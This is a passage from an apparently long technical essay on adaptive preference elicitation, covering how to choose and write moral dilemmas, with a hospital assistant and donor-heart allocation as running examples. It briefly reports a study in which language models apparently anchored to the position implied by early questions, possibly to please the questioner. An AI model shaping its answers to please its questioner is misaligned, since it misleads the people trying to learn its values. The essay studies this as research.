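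Volume removal, a popular rule at the time, had this weakness. It favoured the question expected to remove the most probability from the robot's belief before rescaling. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same movement twice gets the highest possible score. Either answer has a probability of 50% whatever the weights are, so the update halves the probability of every hypothesis. The rule counts this as removing half the belief, but rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 returns the belief to exactly what it was before. Expected information gain gives the same question a score of zero.

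The researchers tested both rules with 15 people in simulations of driving and of tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005), and these questions did not slow the robot's learning in this study. In the two simulations, people also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

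Raising the stakes on both sides of a question can make it easier to answer without changing how it splits the hypotheses. Suppose the patient follows the Bradley-Terry model. If telling scores 2 times the honesty weight and waiting scores 2 times the distress weight, the evenly split question yields 0.12 bits. If both multipliers are 10, every lead is five times as large and the question yields 0.72 bits. Under this model, grave dilemmas are therefore more informative, such as one that weighs a probable cancer against weeks of dread. Real patients may not answer these more consistently, because the model includes only errors caused by small leads, and a patient may also waver because so much is at stake.

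Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, reach a similar conclusion about reward models, which learn from people's comparisons to score a language model's replies. In their analysis, the information in a comparison grows with the square of the difference between the options' features, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one answer. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%, a comparison with a 90% predictable answer can be more informative than an evenly balanced one if its options differ at least 1.7 times as much. More predictable answers require even larger differences. Shen and colleagues liken a very predictable comparison to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. They tested eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models, and two rules that balance large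 feature differences with uncertainty about the answer performed best and most consistently.

### Random choice, the boundary and disagreement

The simplest way to choose is at random. The asker needs no model of the respondent until it fits the weights, and an early mistake can't distort its later choices. But random choice wastes questions on matters that earlier answers have settled. Suppose the patient has said "tell me" to the evasive version, with a 10% error rate. Asking much the same thing again would gain only 0.211 bits. Asking about a case that separates weights of 0.6 and 0.8, such as news that would spoil a daughter's wedding the next day, would gain 0.526 bits.

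Another approach is to ask the question nearest the current decision boundary. The asker fits a single best set of weights to the answers so far, then picks the dilemma whose two options are closest to tied under those weights. Keswani and colleagues describe a version that uses a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two classes of examples. The calculation is quick, and the method works well if respondents rarely make mistakes. If they make mistakes more often, the asker can't tell whether an answer is unpredictable because it doesn't yet know the weights or because the respondent finds the choice difficult, so it may keep asking the same uninformative question.

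Houlsby and colleagues instead maximise the second form of expected information gain, a method they call Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). The asker draws many possible sets of weights from its belief and uses each set to predict the answer to a candidate dilemma. It then looks for a dilemma where the predictions are confident but conflict. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) applies the same formula to pairwise comparisons to learn how a decision-maker weighs competing objectives.

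In one of Houlsby and colleagues' tests, a block of noisy cases lay on the decision boundary. A rule that chose the case with the least predictable answer did poorly there, while BALD largely avoided the noisy cases. The two rules are equivalent on data without noise. Across a range of standard classification tasks, such as telling similar letters apart, all eight competing rules needed more examples than BALD on average to reach the same accuracy. The closest competitor needed a median of only 1.4 more, though it took far more computing time. None of these tasks involved moral choices. BALD sometimes chose badly at the start, when it had little data to fit, so Houlsby and colleagues suggest picking the first few questions at random.

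BALD depends on a good model of the noise. If the assistant assumes that patients make errors 10% of the time on every dilemma, the second term is the same for all of them. BALD then picks the dilemma whose answer is least predictable, so the assistant will ask about the evasive reply even if patients find that question much harder. Keswani and colleagues add that any active method assumes fairly stable preferences and the right kind of model, and may do no better than random choice when these assumptions fail.

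All the rules above choose one question at a time. Planning the best whole sequence is computationally intractable, but choosing questions one by one may lose little information. Bıyık and colleagues show that an asker that maximises information gain at each step is guaranteed to gather at least 90% as much information as the best possible sequence if it asks about 2.3 times as many questions. This is the worst case, and the usual gap may be much smaller.

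### Shrinking the region of possible weights

In cutting-plane methods, the asker tracks the region of weights that fit every answer so far, without assigning probabilities to them. With only honesty and distress to weigh, the region starts as a line from 0 to 1, and the original case of the shadow cuts it at 0.5. With a third value, such as privacy, the region starts as a triangle. Each dilemma then divides it along the straight line where the two options score the same, and the asker keeps the side that matches the answer.

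If all the weights in the region are equally likely and nobody makes mistakes, halving the region gains exactly 1 bit. The asker can't always halve it exactly, but a cut through the middle comes close. *A Utility Theory Based Interactive Approach to Robustness in Linear Optimization* (2013) cites a proof by Grünbaum that any cut through the centre of gravity removes at least about 37% of the region. Ten such cuts would leave at most about 1% of it.

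The centre of gravity is hard to compute when there are many values, so practical methods use a substitute. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, use the analytic centre, the point that makes the product of its distances from the region's edges as large as possible. Their cutting-plane method repeats these steps:

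1. Find the analytic centre of the region.
2. Find the direction in which the weights around it are least certain.
3. Construct two options that score the same at the centre and differ along that direction.
4. Ask which is better, and discard the weights that contradict the answer.
5. Stop when the region is narrow enough in every direction.

In tests on simulated respondents with six weights to learn, the method reached the target accuracy within about 50 questions, while random questioning had not reached it after 250.

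If successive cuts are nearly parallel, the region can lose most of its area and still be long in one direction. The asker might then know precisely how the patient weighs honesty against distress but almost nothing about how either compares with privacy. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, prevent this by choosing the cuts first and then constructing questions that produce them. In each round they make a set of cuts at right angles to one another, through the centre of the smallest ball that contains the region. They prove that the region's greatest width shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every round, which nobody had shown for earlier methods of this kind. This guarantee is the method's main advantage, since in their experiments with weighted sums it converged about as fast as the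 older method of Toubia and colleagues.

The proof assumes that respondents make no errors. In the basic cutting-plane method, an error can't be undone. If a patient with an honesty weight of 0.6 mistakenly says "wait" to the original case, the assistant permanently discards every weight above 0.5, including the true one. A Bayesian asker would only treat those weights as less likely. Zilberstein and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping any weights that contradict an answer by less than a set margin. They also compared their final method, which follows the cutting planes with a second search, against a rule that finds each weight by binary search. The two needed almost the same number of questions when answers were perfect, but the final method had 30% less error when answers were noisy.

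### Finding one number by halving the range

When only one number is unknown, cutting planes reduce to a binary search. An example is how much priority someone gives to the worst-off when harm falls on several groups. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, represent this priority by a number p in a formula for overall harm:

overall harm = (w₁ × s₁^p + w₂ × s₂^p + …)^(1/p)

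Here s₁ is the harm to the first group and w₁ is that group's weight. The asker already knows this weight, which could be the group's share of the population. When p is 1, the formula gives the average harm, as a utilitarian would want. As p rises, the worst-off group counts for more, and when p is infinite, only that group's harm matters.

Suppose two equally large wards share one night nurse. Under the first plan, patients on one ward wait ten minutes for pain relief and patients on the other don't wait at all. Under the second plan, everyone waits 7.5 minutes. Someone with a p of 1 prefers the first plan, because the average wait is only 5 minutes. Someone who cares only about the worst-off prefers the second. The plans tie when p is about 2.4, so the respondent's choice shows whether their p is above or below that value.

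If the respondent chooses the equal plan, the next question raises the shared wait to 8.75 minutes, where the two plans tie at a p of about 5.2. If they choose the unequal plan, the shared wait drops to 6.25 minutes and the tie moves to a p of about 1.5. Each answer halves the range of waiting times that could contain the respondent's tipping point. Halving this range makes more sense than halving the range of p, because large values of p hardly differ in practice. For the same reason, Becquey and colleagues measure error by how much overall harm can differ between two values of p. Their search needed 10 questions or fewer on average to bring this error within 0.0001, and never more than 25.

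Becquey and colleagues tested the method on four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4, in a scenario about disaster relief. All four ended up roughly utilitarian when the search started at a p of 1, but tended to come out more egalitarian when it started at infinity. The researchers suspect that the models stuck to the position implied by the first questions, perhaps to please the questioner, and suggest mixing in random dilemmas to prevent this.

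A binary search narrows the range after every answer, even if the respondent answers at random, so a precise final estimate is no evidence of a stable value. An asker can get some evidence by running the search from both ends and checking whether the results agree, which they did not in this experiment.

### When to stop asking

An asker can stop when its estimate is precise enough, as Zilberstein and colleagues' method does. Bıyık and colleagues instead assign a penalty to each question and stop when the best remaining question would gain less than its penalty. They prove that looking further ahead would not change this decision. Earlier answers can only reduce what later ones add, so if no single question is worth asking now, no series of questions is either.

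Both rules can keep the asker busy with details that don't affect what it does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to information gain for this reason. Their program, which asks only when a question is worth its cost, measures that worth by the value of information:

value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

Suppose the assistant only has to decide whether to mention the shadow tonight. The value of telling is the patient's honesty weight, and the value of waiting is their distress weight. Before any questions, each option has an expected value of 0.5. Asking about the evasive reply, with a 10% error rate, would raise the expected value of the better option to 0.66, so the question is worth 0.16. With a 25% error rate, it is worth 0.10, while the easier question about the lie is worth 0.12. The easier question is still better, but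 by a much smaller margin than when measured in bits. Much of the information it provides only distinguishes a weight of 0.2 from one of 0.4, and the assistant would wait until morning in either case.

Suppose the assistant asks about the evasive reply, with a 10% error rate, and the patient says "tell me". Asking about the wedding would then gain another 0.526 bits but have no value for tonight's decision. Even if the patient wanted to wait in the wedding case, the expected honesty weight would be 0.57, and telling them about the shadow would still be better. If the assistant also expects to face decisions like the one about the wedding, the question has value, so the calculation needs to cover the decisions likely to come up.

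Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches in their test with ambiguous questions. When the assistant had only one chance to answer, a version that maximised information gain and one that asked until its uncertainty fell below a set level were both about as accurate as the version that used the value of information. But with GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the value-of-information version.

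Their program considers only one question at a time, which they acknowledge is short-sighted. Bıyık and colleagues' proof does not apply here, because two questions can be valuable together when neither is valuable alone. After the patient has said "tell me" once, a single contrary answer to a similar question would return the assistant to even odds without changing its decision, so one more question is worth nothing. Two contrary answers would change the decision, and the chance of getting them makes two more questions worth about 0.03.

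The assistant can guard against stopping too early by calculating the value of knowing the weights perfectly, which is the average loss that Chajewska and colleagues' program compared with its threshold. After the first "tell me", this value is 0.04. If the burden of answering one question, in time and worry, is 0.05 on the same scale, the assistant can safely stop and tell the patient about the shadow. If the burden is only 0.01, two more questions are worth asking, although a program that looks one question ahead would stop.

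## Writing dilemmas in natural language

The rules for choosing a question assume that someone has already written the questions. Small changes in wording can change the answer. Researchers now leave much of the writing to language models, which can produce thousands of cases. Chiu and colleagues also give an ethical reason. The obvious alternative is to collect people's real troubles from forums such as Reddit, but the people who posted them may not know how researchers will use them.

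### From two values to a finished dilemma

A full pipeline has six steps, though few projects follow all of them in this order:

1. Pick two values that can conflict.
2. Draft a situation and two actions, one for each value.
3. Write variants that change the stakes or the framing.
4. Label the values that each action serves.
5. Discard drafts that fail a quality check.
6. Remove near-duplicates.

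The first step is easy for the hospital assistant because it already has two values to compare, honesty and being spared distress. An asker with no particular pair in mind can use a theory of which values tend to conflict. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with values that share a motivation next to each other and conflicting values far apart. He also sorted them into four broad groups. Poole and Jahanbakhsh paired values from different groups, which gave them 132 pairs, and had language models write about a dozen scenarios for each pair.

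*DailyDilemmas*, an early template for this kind of work, started from everyday actions instead. Chiu and colleagues took an action from an existing collection, such as eating food you don't like, and had GPT-4 build a dilemma around it in three parts: a background (dinner at a friend's house), a conflict point (the friend's effort) and a question about what to do. For each choice, GPT-4 then wrote an 80-word story about what might go wrong and listed the people affected and the values at stake for them.

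Because the values come last in this order, the generator determines which ones appear. GPT-4 wrote more than 50,000 dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues dropped values that appeared in fewer than 100 of them and sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics. When they matched the values to Aristotle's virtues, truthfulness still made up more than half, which they suggest may come from the effort to train honest models. An asker that drew its questions from this set would learn much more about honesty than about patience. Starting from pairs of values lets the asker control which values it covers.

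Chiu and colleagues also checked whether the dilemmas resembled real ones. They took 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, found the three closest generated dilemmas for each, and judged about half of these similar to the post. Because the researchers did the judging themselves, this is modest evidence of realism.

Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) object in *D2VBench* that such dilemmas are too simple, because each contains a single conflict and real dilemmas seldom involve only one. Their set of 10,000 Chinese-language dilemmas, released in July 2026, starts from 158 manually defined value concepts. For each concept, a language model lists everyday scenarios and the roles people play in them. It then writes a first-person dilemma for a role, with internal doubts and outside obstacles, and proposes four possible actions. Human annotators discard poor drafts,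 check that the actions are reasonable, and add plausible reasons for acting against the value.

One of the dilemmas is about a pesticide dealer whose products have poisoned a river. The government will ban them within three months. The dealer would like to switch to safer methods, but farmers resist, the dealer's father calls it a betrayal of the family, and competitors threaten a boycott. These details make the dilemma more lifelike than a dinner party, but they also make it harder for an asker to learn value weights from the answer, because a dealer who keeps selling may be thinking of the father, the boycott or the farmers. The extra detail suits Hao and colleagues, who want to score how well language models reason about hard cases. An asker that wants value weights would do better to begin with two values and add complications one at a time.

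The last step is to remove duplicates, usually with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. Hao and colleagues applied this check to the basic scenarios and again to the finished dilemmas. Duplicates do more harm in a short interview than in a benchmark, because a patient who recognises a case will probably repeat the earlier answer.

### What makes a dilemma usable

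A well-written dilemma can still reveal nothing about the respondent's values. It needs a real conflict, because otherwise everyone gives the same answer. Both options must be defensible, or respondents will choose the respectable one regardless of their values. The wording must not favour either option. Each option must be clearly linked to the value it is meant to serve, because the asker will use the answer to update its belief about that value. There should be no obvious third option.

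Poole and Jahanbakhsh automated most of these checks. Their generator wrote each scenario as a request for advice, with a short reply for each side. Three language models then judged whether the two sides really conflicted, whether they were about equally defensible, and whether the rhetoric was balanced. To check the link from action to value, the judges named one primary value and up to four secondary values for each side. The primary value had to be unmistakably present and match one of the two values used to write the scenario. The final set contained 1,501 scenarios.

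The check on primary values is the most useful part for an asker. The assistant might draft a case meant to set honesty against being spared distress, only for the judges to say that telling the patient mainly serves health, because treatment could begin sooner. If that case were used, the answer would shift the wrong weight. The filter's weakness is that GPT-5 was among both the writers and the judges, and a model may overlook the same flaws when judging its draft as it did when writing it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared a related automatic rater with 51 participants on how strongly replies expressed particular values, and found a correlation of 0.48. That is good enough to weed out bad drafts in bulk, but a hospital should have people read the few dilemmas it will actually use.

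### The third way out

Most of these filters don't check whether a dilemma has a third option, and people are quick to find one. For example, the dinner guest can eat a little, praise the effort and mention the disliked ingredient another time.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, measured how much this matters. They used 307 dilemmas, about half based on film plots and the rest on AIRiskDilemmas, an earlier set of hard choices for AI systems. They kept the two original actions and added a compromise, which keeps something from each side, and a reframed option, which changes the problem, for example by bringing in someone the dilemma had left out. Five people and 15 language models judged each dilemma.

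People chose one of the added options about equally often whether a person or GPT-5 had written them (60.4% against 62.2%). The language models, on average, chose them 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the gap may partly reflect the dilemmas themselves. Models from other developers also showed the gap, so it is unlikely that GPT-5 was simply favouring its own work.

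The extra options also changed which values people seemed to hold. In the film-based dilemmas, truthfulness's share of the values behind people's choices fell by 3.5 percentage points and justice's fell by 3.7, while wisdom's rose by 5.8. A language model assigned these labels, and it may label almost any compromise as wisdom. Even so, we can't assume that someone forced to choose between two actions would choose the same one if they were free to do something else.

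A forced choice can still be good evidence about weights. A patient who would rather have a compromise can usually say which side they would take if there were none. But they may silently assume that the assistant will soften the news or call the specialist at home, and so answer a different question from the one posed. The asker can rule out these assumptions in the text, or offer the compromise openly and learn from the answer.

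In the shadow case, where honesty weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are equally likely, a compromise might be to say that one image needs a closer look and leave the details for the morning. If it serves each value at 0.7 of full strength, it scores 0.7 for every patient, because the two weights add up to 1. Patients with a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 choose the compromise, and those with 0.2 or 0.8 choose one of the original options. With no errors, the three-way question yields 1.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two-way version.

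If the compromise serves both values at 0.9, all four kinds of patient choose it and the assistant learns nothing. If it serves both at 0.5, none of them chooses it. The weighted sum therefore predicts that people will choose a compromise only if it preserves, on average, more than half of what it trades away. People who choose compromises that seem worse than this may dislike giving up a value entirely, and the model needs a term for that dislike.

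Another way to find missing options is to let respondents answer in their own words first. Hao and colleagues do this with the language models they test. Two other models then match each answer to any of the four prepared actions that fit it, and one answer can match several. An asker could test a draft on a few people in the same way. If many of their answers match none of the listed actions, the dilemma has a way out that its writer overlooked.

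### Aiming at what is still unknown

A pipeline that writes dilemmas without taking the respondent into account will produce many whose answers are easy to guess. Three projects, all built to test language models, make the generator search for informative dilemmas.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases on which models disagree, in order to find gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write a user request for each pair. Each request also had two variants, one leaning towards each value. In one request, a user who presents to the board in half an hour wants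 a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%, with no caveats. After removing refusals and incomplete drafts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from four companies replied to the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers used this scale to score every reply on both values. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and took the larger as the measure of disagreement. A standard deviation of 1.5 or more guarantees that at least two models differ by at least 3 points, which is the gap between strong support and neutrality. More than 70,000 requests showed substantial divergence across most of the models. When removing duplicates, the researchers favoured whichever of two similar requests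 divided the models more.

Requests that produced more disagreement did reveal more problems. Three models judged the replies of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. All five models failed the check on 0.7% of the requests where they had disagreed little, and on 9.7% of those where they had disagreed most. The judges agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the specification differently.

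The method resembles Bayesian active learning by disagreement, but uses twelve real models instead of twelve sets of weights sampled from the asker's belief. The disagreement score uses a single score per model for each value, so it doesn't separate lasting differences in values from the variation between one model's repeated answers. An asker could repeat each question a few times and subtract that variation. It could also replace the list of values. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a LessWrong post, suggests that researchers put their own values into Zhang and colleagues' prompts.

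The leaning variants can also show whether a person's answer depends on the wording. If the assistant poses a case to a patient once in words that favour honesty and once in words that favour comfort, and the patient's answer follows the wording, the answers do not reveal how much weight the patient gives each value. An assistant that posed only one variant would mistake the effect of the wording for the patient's preference.

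The second approach writes questions for one respondent at a time. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar*, adapted it from computerised exams, which give harder questions to students who do well. Their system, GETA, assumes that the chance of an acceptable answer depends on the model's level *a*, the question's difficulty *b*, and a number *c* for how sharply the question separates levels:

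P(acceptable answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(a − b)))

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer lets us estimate *a*. It equals c² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability above. For a given *c*, it is highest when p is 50%, which happens when the difficulty equals the level. GETA therefore estimates the level, uses a language model to write new questions at that difficulty, and updates the estimate. It uses the answers of all the models under test to check each question's real difficulty. GETA then trains the question-writing model on questions whose difficulty was far from the target, so that it learns to write harder ones as the models under test improve.

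GETA used about 150 questions per model, and its scores agreed better with public safety rankings and results on unseen test questions than older methods' scores did. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, it reached 0.875, compared with 0.759 for a version with neither the generator nor the new way of estimating difficulty. Removing only the generator lowered the score by less than 0.02, so most of the gain came from the new way of estimating difficulty. Writing fresh questions mattered more for keeping the test out of the models' training data.

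GETA measures how far a model conforms to fixed standards on bias, ethics and toxicity, where one answer counts as right, but its formula also applies to dilemmas. In the shadow case, telling leads by 2 × (honesty weight − 0.5), so the honesty weight replaces *a* and the tie at 0.5 replaces the difficulty. For a patient whose weight seems to be about 0.7, the generator should write a case with more distress at stake, so that it ties at 0.7. The caution about close calls applies here too. The method also relies on a single estimate, which may be far off after one or two answers.

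The third approach rewrites the questions to bring out differences. In *AdAEM*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Yao, Duan and colleagues argue that standard value questions are so generic or outdated that most models answer them alike. Their algorithm puts questions to models from different cultures and periods, then uses the responses to steer the next questions towards controversial topics. An information-theoretic objective rewards questions that distinguish the models. *AdAEM* covers only Schwartz's values, in English. A topic that divides models from two countries may not divide two patients on the same ward, so an asker using this method would need a panel that resembles its respondents.

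### Estimating information gain from text

Expected information gain is easy to calculate when the hypotheses are four numbers. When a hypothesis is a paragraph about what a patient cares about, and a question is another paragraph, the asker needs some way to find the probabilities. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, get them from a language model:

1. The model writes a varied set of hypotheses that fit the answers so far.
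2. It checks each one against every earlier answer and throws out those that make an answer too improbable. The rest count equally.
3. It proposes several multiple-choice questions.
4. For each question, it estimates how probable each answer would be if a given hypothesis were true.
5. The program calculates each question's expected information gain from these probabilities and asks the question with the largest gain.

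Their example is a game of Twenty Questions in which the hidden person is a man born in the twentieth century. If the question is whether he is European, the answer has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Only 0.17 bits would remain if the asker knew who he was, so the gain is 0.80 bits. If the question is whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal, the answer is nearly as unpredictable, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain because knowing who he is hardly helps predict it. Moral questions easily go wrong in the same way, since a case full of unfamiliar detail may divide patients evenly for reasons unrelated to the values in question.

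Across six language models and three kinds of hidden target, the method found the answer 37.4 percentage points more often than the same models did when told to ask good questions. With GPT-4o and animals as the hidden targets, the success rate rose from 45% to 93%. Most parts of the method were necessary. When GPT-4o saw the same hypotheses and candidate questions but chose the question by its own judgment, it succeeded 70% of the time. Without the check against earlier answers, it succeeded only 25% of the time, because its guesses often contradicted those answers.

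Choudhury and colleagues also tried the method on film tastes, which are closer to values. Another language model played a user with a written profile, and the questioner had five questions to learn the user's preferences. The method improved recommendations less than it had improved results in the game, most clearly when the questioner and user were different kinds of model. I expect learning moral preferences to be more like learning film tastes than identifying an animal, since few answers rule out a profile.

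The check in step 2 needs to be less strict for moral questions, because one answer given by a tired respondent could permanently eliminate the correct profile, as in the basic cutting-plane method. Weighting the profiles by how well they predict the answers avoids this.

*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) treats uncertainty about a person as uncertainty about the answers that person has yet to give, so it needs no explicit hypotheses. The method first trains a language model on the question-and-answer records of many earlier people. For a new person, the model simulates answers to each candidate question and calculates how much they would reduce its uncertainty about the person's answers to a set of target questions. It then asks the question it expects to reduce that uncertainty most. The hospital assistant's target questions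 could be the decisions it expects to face, such as whether this patient would want to hear at night about a shadow.

The researchers tested this on political opinion polls, school mathematics and Twenty Questions. In each trial, the model chose from 20 existing questions to predict a person's answers to five others. It beat random choice in all three settings. When fewer than 30% of people shared the person's answer to one of those five, the gain over random choice was about five times as large as the overall gain in the polls, and more than ten times as large in the other two settings. Patients whose wishes match most other patients' need few questions anyway, so the method helps most with those whom a standard policy would serve badly.

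The training was essential. In Twenty Questions, when the same language model chose questions by information gain without it, accuracy on the unusual answers was almost 15% lower than with randomly chosen questions. Choudhury and colleagues' result without the check on hypotheses also suggests that a language model that has only read the earlier answers gives poor estimates of what remains uncertain. Wang and colleagues' method needs records from earlier respondents. It selects questions but doesn't write them, so an asker could use a pipeline to write the candidates and this method to choose among them.

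### Three drafts for the patient

Suppose the pipeline has produced three drafts for the hospital assistant:

- Draft A: A scan shows a shadow. Should the assistant tell you the truth, or deceive you until morning?
- Draft B: A scan shows a shadow, and your daughter is asleep in the chair beside you, with an important exam tomorrow. If the assistant tells you tonight, she will wake and hear it too. Should it tell you, or leave it to the specialist in the morning?
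- Draft C: It is ten at night, and a scan shows a small shadow that is probably harmless. Nothing can be done before the specialist comes at nine. You ask whether anything turned up. The assistant can mention the shadow, which may cost you your sleep, or say that the specialist will go through the results in the morning. It can't ask whether you want to know, because the question would give the answer away.

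For each honesty weight, the assistant estimates how likely a patient with that weight would be to say "tell me", as in step 4 of BED-LLM. The estimates here are invented.

| Draft | Chance of "tell me" at weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the weight were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 90%, 95%, 95% | 0.469 bits | 0.441 bits | 0.028 bits |
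| B | 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.993 bits | 0.956 bits | 0.037 bits |
| C | 10%, 25%, 75%, 90% | 1.000 bits | 0.640 bits | 0.360 bits |

Draft A is poorly balanced because few people will ask a machine to deceive them, even if they would gladly have waited until morning. Draft B is worded fairly, and its answer is almost as hard to predict as Draft C's, so a rule based only on unpredictability would rate the two about equally. But much of the choice in Draft B depends on how the patient feels about waking the daughter, which the honesty weight doesn't predict. Draft C yields about ten times as much information as either of the others. It also prevents two ways of avoiding the dilemma by ruling out treatment overnight and a tactful question first.

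Draft B could still be useful later. The assistant could rewrite it to match Draft C in everything except the daughter. If a patient answers "tell me" to Draft C and "wait" to the new version, the daughter's night's sleep probably matters to them. The assistant couldn't learn this from either case alone.

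## Questioning people: comparisons, conversations and reasons

Once the assistant has a good dilemma, it has to decide what kind of answer to accept. It can offer two options and record which one the patient picks, or it can let the patient talk and ask why. Choices are easier than reasons to turn into weights, but a patient who gives a reason may mention a value the assistant had left off its list.

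Zilberstein and colleagues followed the first approach from the opening question to a working policy. They wanted to learn how people would like the United States to allocate donor hearts, and used their cutting-plane method to choose the questions.

### Asking about results instead of patients

Studies of organ allocation usually ask people about individual decisions, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. The US transplant network used a similar comparison for its new system of scoring candidates, showing people pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, and asking which should count for more.

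Zilberstein and colleagues argue that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone who says that distance should count for little may have no idea how many patients would die each year under that rule. The researchers therefore asked people what the whole system should achieve, and left a computer to find the rule that comes closest. Each question compared two sets of results on six objectives:

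- the years of life gained per donated heart
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive their first year on the waiting list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match, such as those with blood type O
- the distance the average heart travels

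In one comparison, Option B gains 10.4 years of life per heart and Option A gains 9.7. Option B also has 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from distressed communities. The respondent can pick either option or answer "too close to call". Without that third answer, a respondent who saw no difference would have to guess, and the guess might lead the program to discard the true weights. The program can also learn from "too close to call", because it means the two options score about the same.

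The hospital assistant could also ask about outcomes, by describing two possible fortnights instead of asking whether to mention the shadow tonight. In one, the patient hears every result within the hour and sleeps badly on three nights. In the other, the patient hears each result the next morning and sleeps well. The patient then doesn't have to work out what a rule about scans would lead to.

But people also care about how results are achieved. A patient may refuse to be deceived however much it would improve their sleep, and they can't express this by comparing fortnights. In the heart study, none of the six objectives could express the belief that the patient who has waited longest should come first. Questions about results suit a planner who makes thousands of similar decisions, but an assistant that talks to one patient also has to ask how that patient wants to be treated.

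### Finding the weights in two phases

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if a program assumes only that people prefer more of each good thing, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. They therefore assume that each person scores outcomes with a weighted sum.

The program starts with up to 30 cutting-plane questions. These shrink the region of possible weights quickly at first, but progress can stall before the estimate is precise. A second phase then takes over, which the researchers call sieving. It relies on a geometric fact. Suppose the scores in every set of results are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The set that a respondent likes best then has scores in the same proportions as their weights. For a patient who weighs honesty at 0.8 and comfort at 0.6, a result with exactly those scores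 is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1. Full honesty with no comfort is worth only 0.8. Finding someone's favourite result therefore reveals their weights. The program does this as follows:

1. List millions of candidate results, and strike out any that could not be the favourite given the answers so far.
2. Draw a small random sample from the rest, and have the respondent put it in order through pairwise comparisons.
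3. Use that order to work out which other candidates cannot beat the best one in the sample, and strike them out too.
4. Repeat until only a few candidates remain, then compare those directly.

The third step saves the most effort, because it eliminates candidates that the respondent never sees. If the respondent makes no errors, each round removes at least half of the remaining candidates on average.

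### What forty answers revealed

Twenty-six people completed the process, answering an average of 39.8 questions each (range 17 to 74). Each then answered ten randomly chosen validation questions, which the program had not used to fit the weights. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding answers of "too close to call".

The researchers also report 93.6% accuracy on a lenient test, which counts a prediction as correct if the option the person chose scored no more than 0.1 below the predicted one. Under the average weights below, Option B in the example scores about 0.08 higher than Option A. If the tolerance applies to weights that add up to 1, either answer would count as correct, even though the options differ by 692 deaths a year. The 93.6% figure suggests that most of the wrong predictions involved options with similar scores.

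| Objective | Scale | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplants within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants, distressed communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplants, hard-to-match patients | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Distance travelled | 1,000 to 0 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

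These weights can't be interpreted without their scales. The life-years weight of 0.37 is the value of moving from 5 to 22 years of life per heart, so one extra year is worth about 0.022. One percentage point of survival on the waiting list is worth 0.0056. The average respondent would therefore give up about four points of survival for one more year of life per heart. If the scale had run from 5 to 12 years, people with the same values would have had a smaller weight on life-years.

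Another 22 people, 46% of everyone who started, gave up after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers removed them from the study. The average of 39.8 questions therefore describes only those who finished. The respondents came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had a doctorate. Their answers show that the method can work with willing and well-educated volunteers, but are weak evidence of what Americans in general want. A sick patient may well give up sooner than the volunteers did.

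Zilberstein and colleagues then used the average weights to train an allocation policy on records from January to March 2019, and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. Scored by those weights, the policy achieved 95% of what a planner with perfect foresight could have, compared with 66% for the current US rules. It raised the predicted years of life gained per heart from 4.5 to 10.1, but also raised the average distance hearts travelled from 610 to 731 miles.

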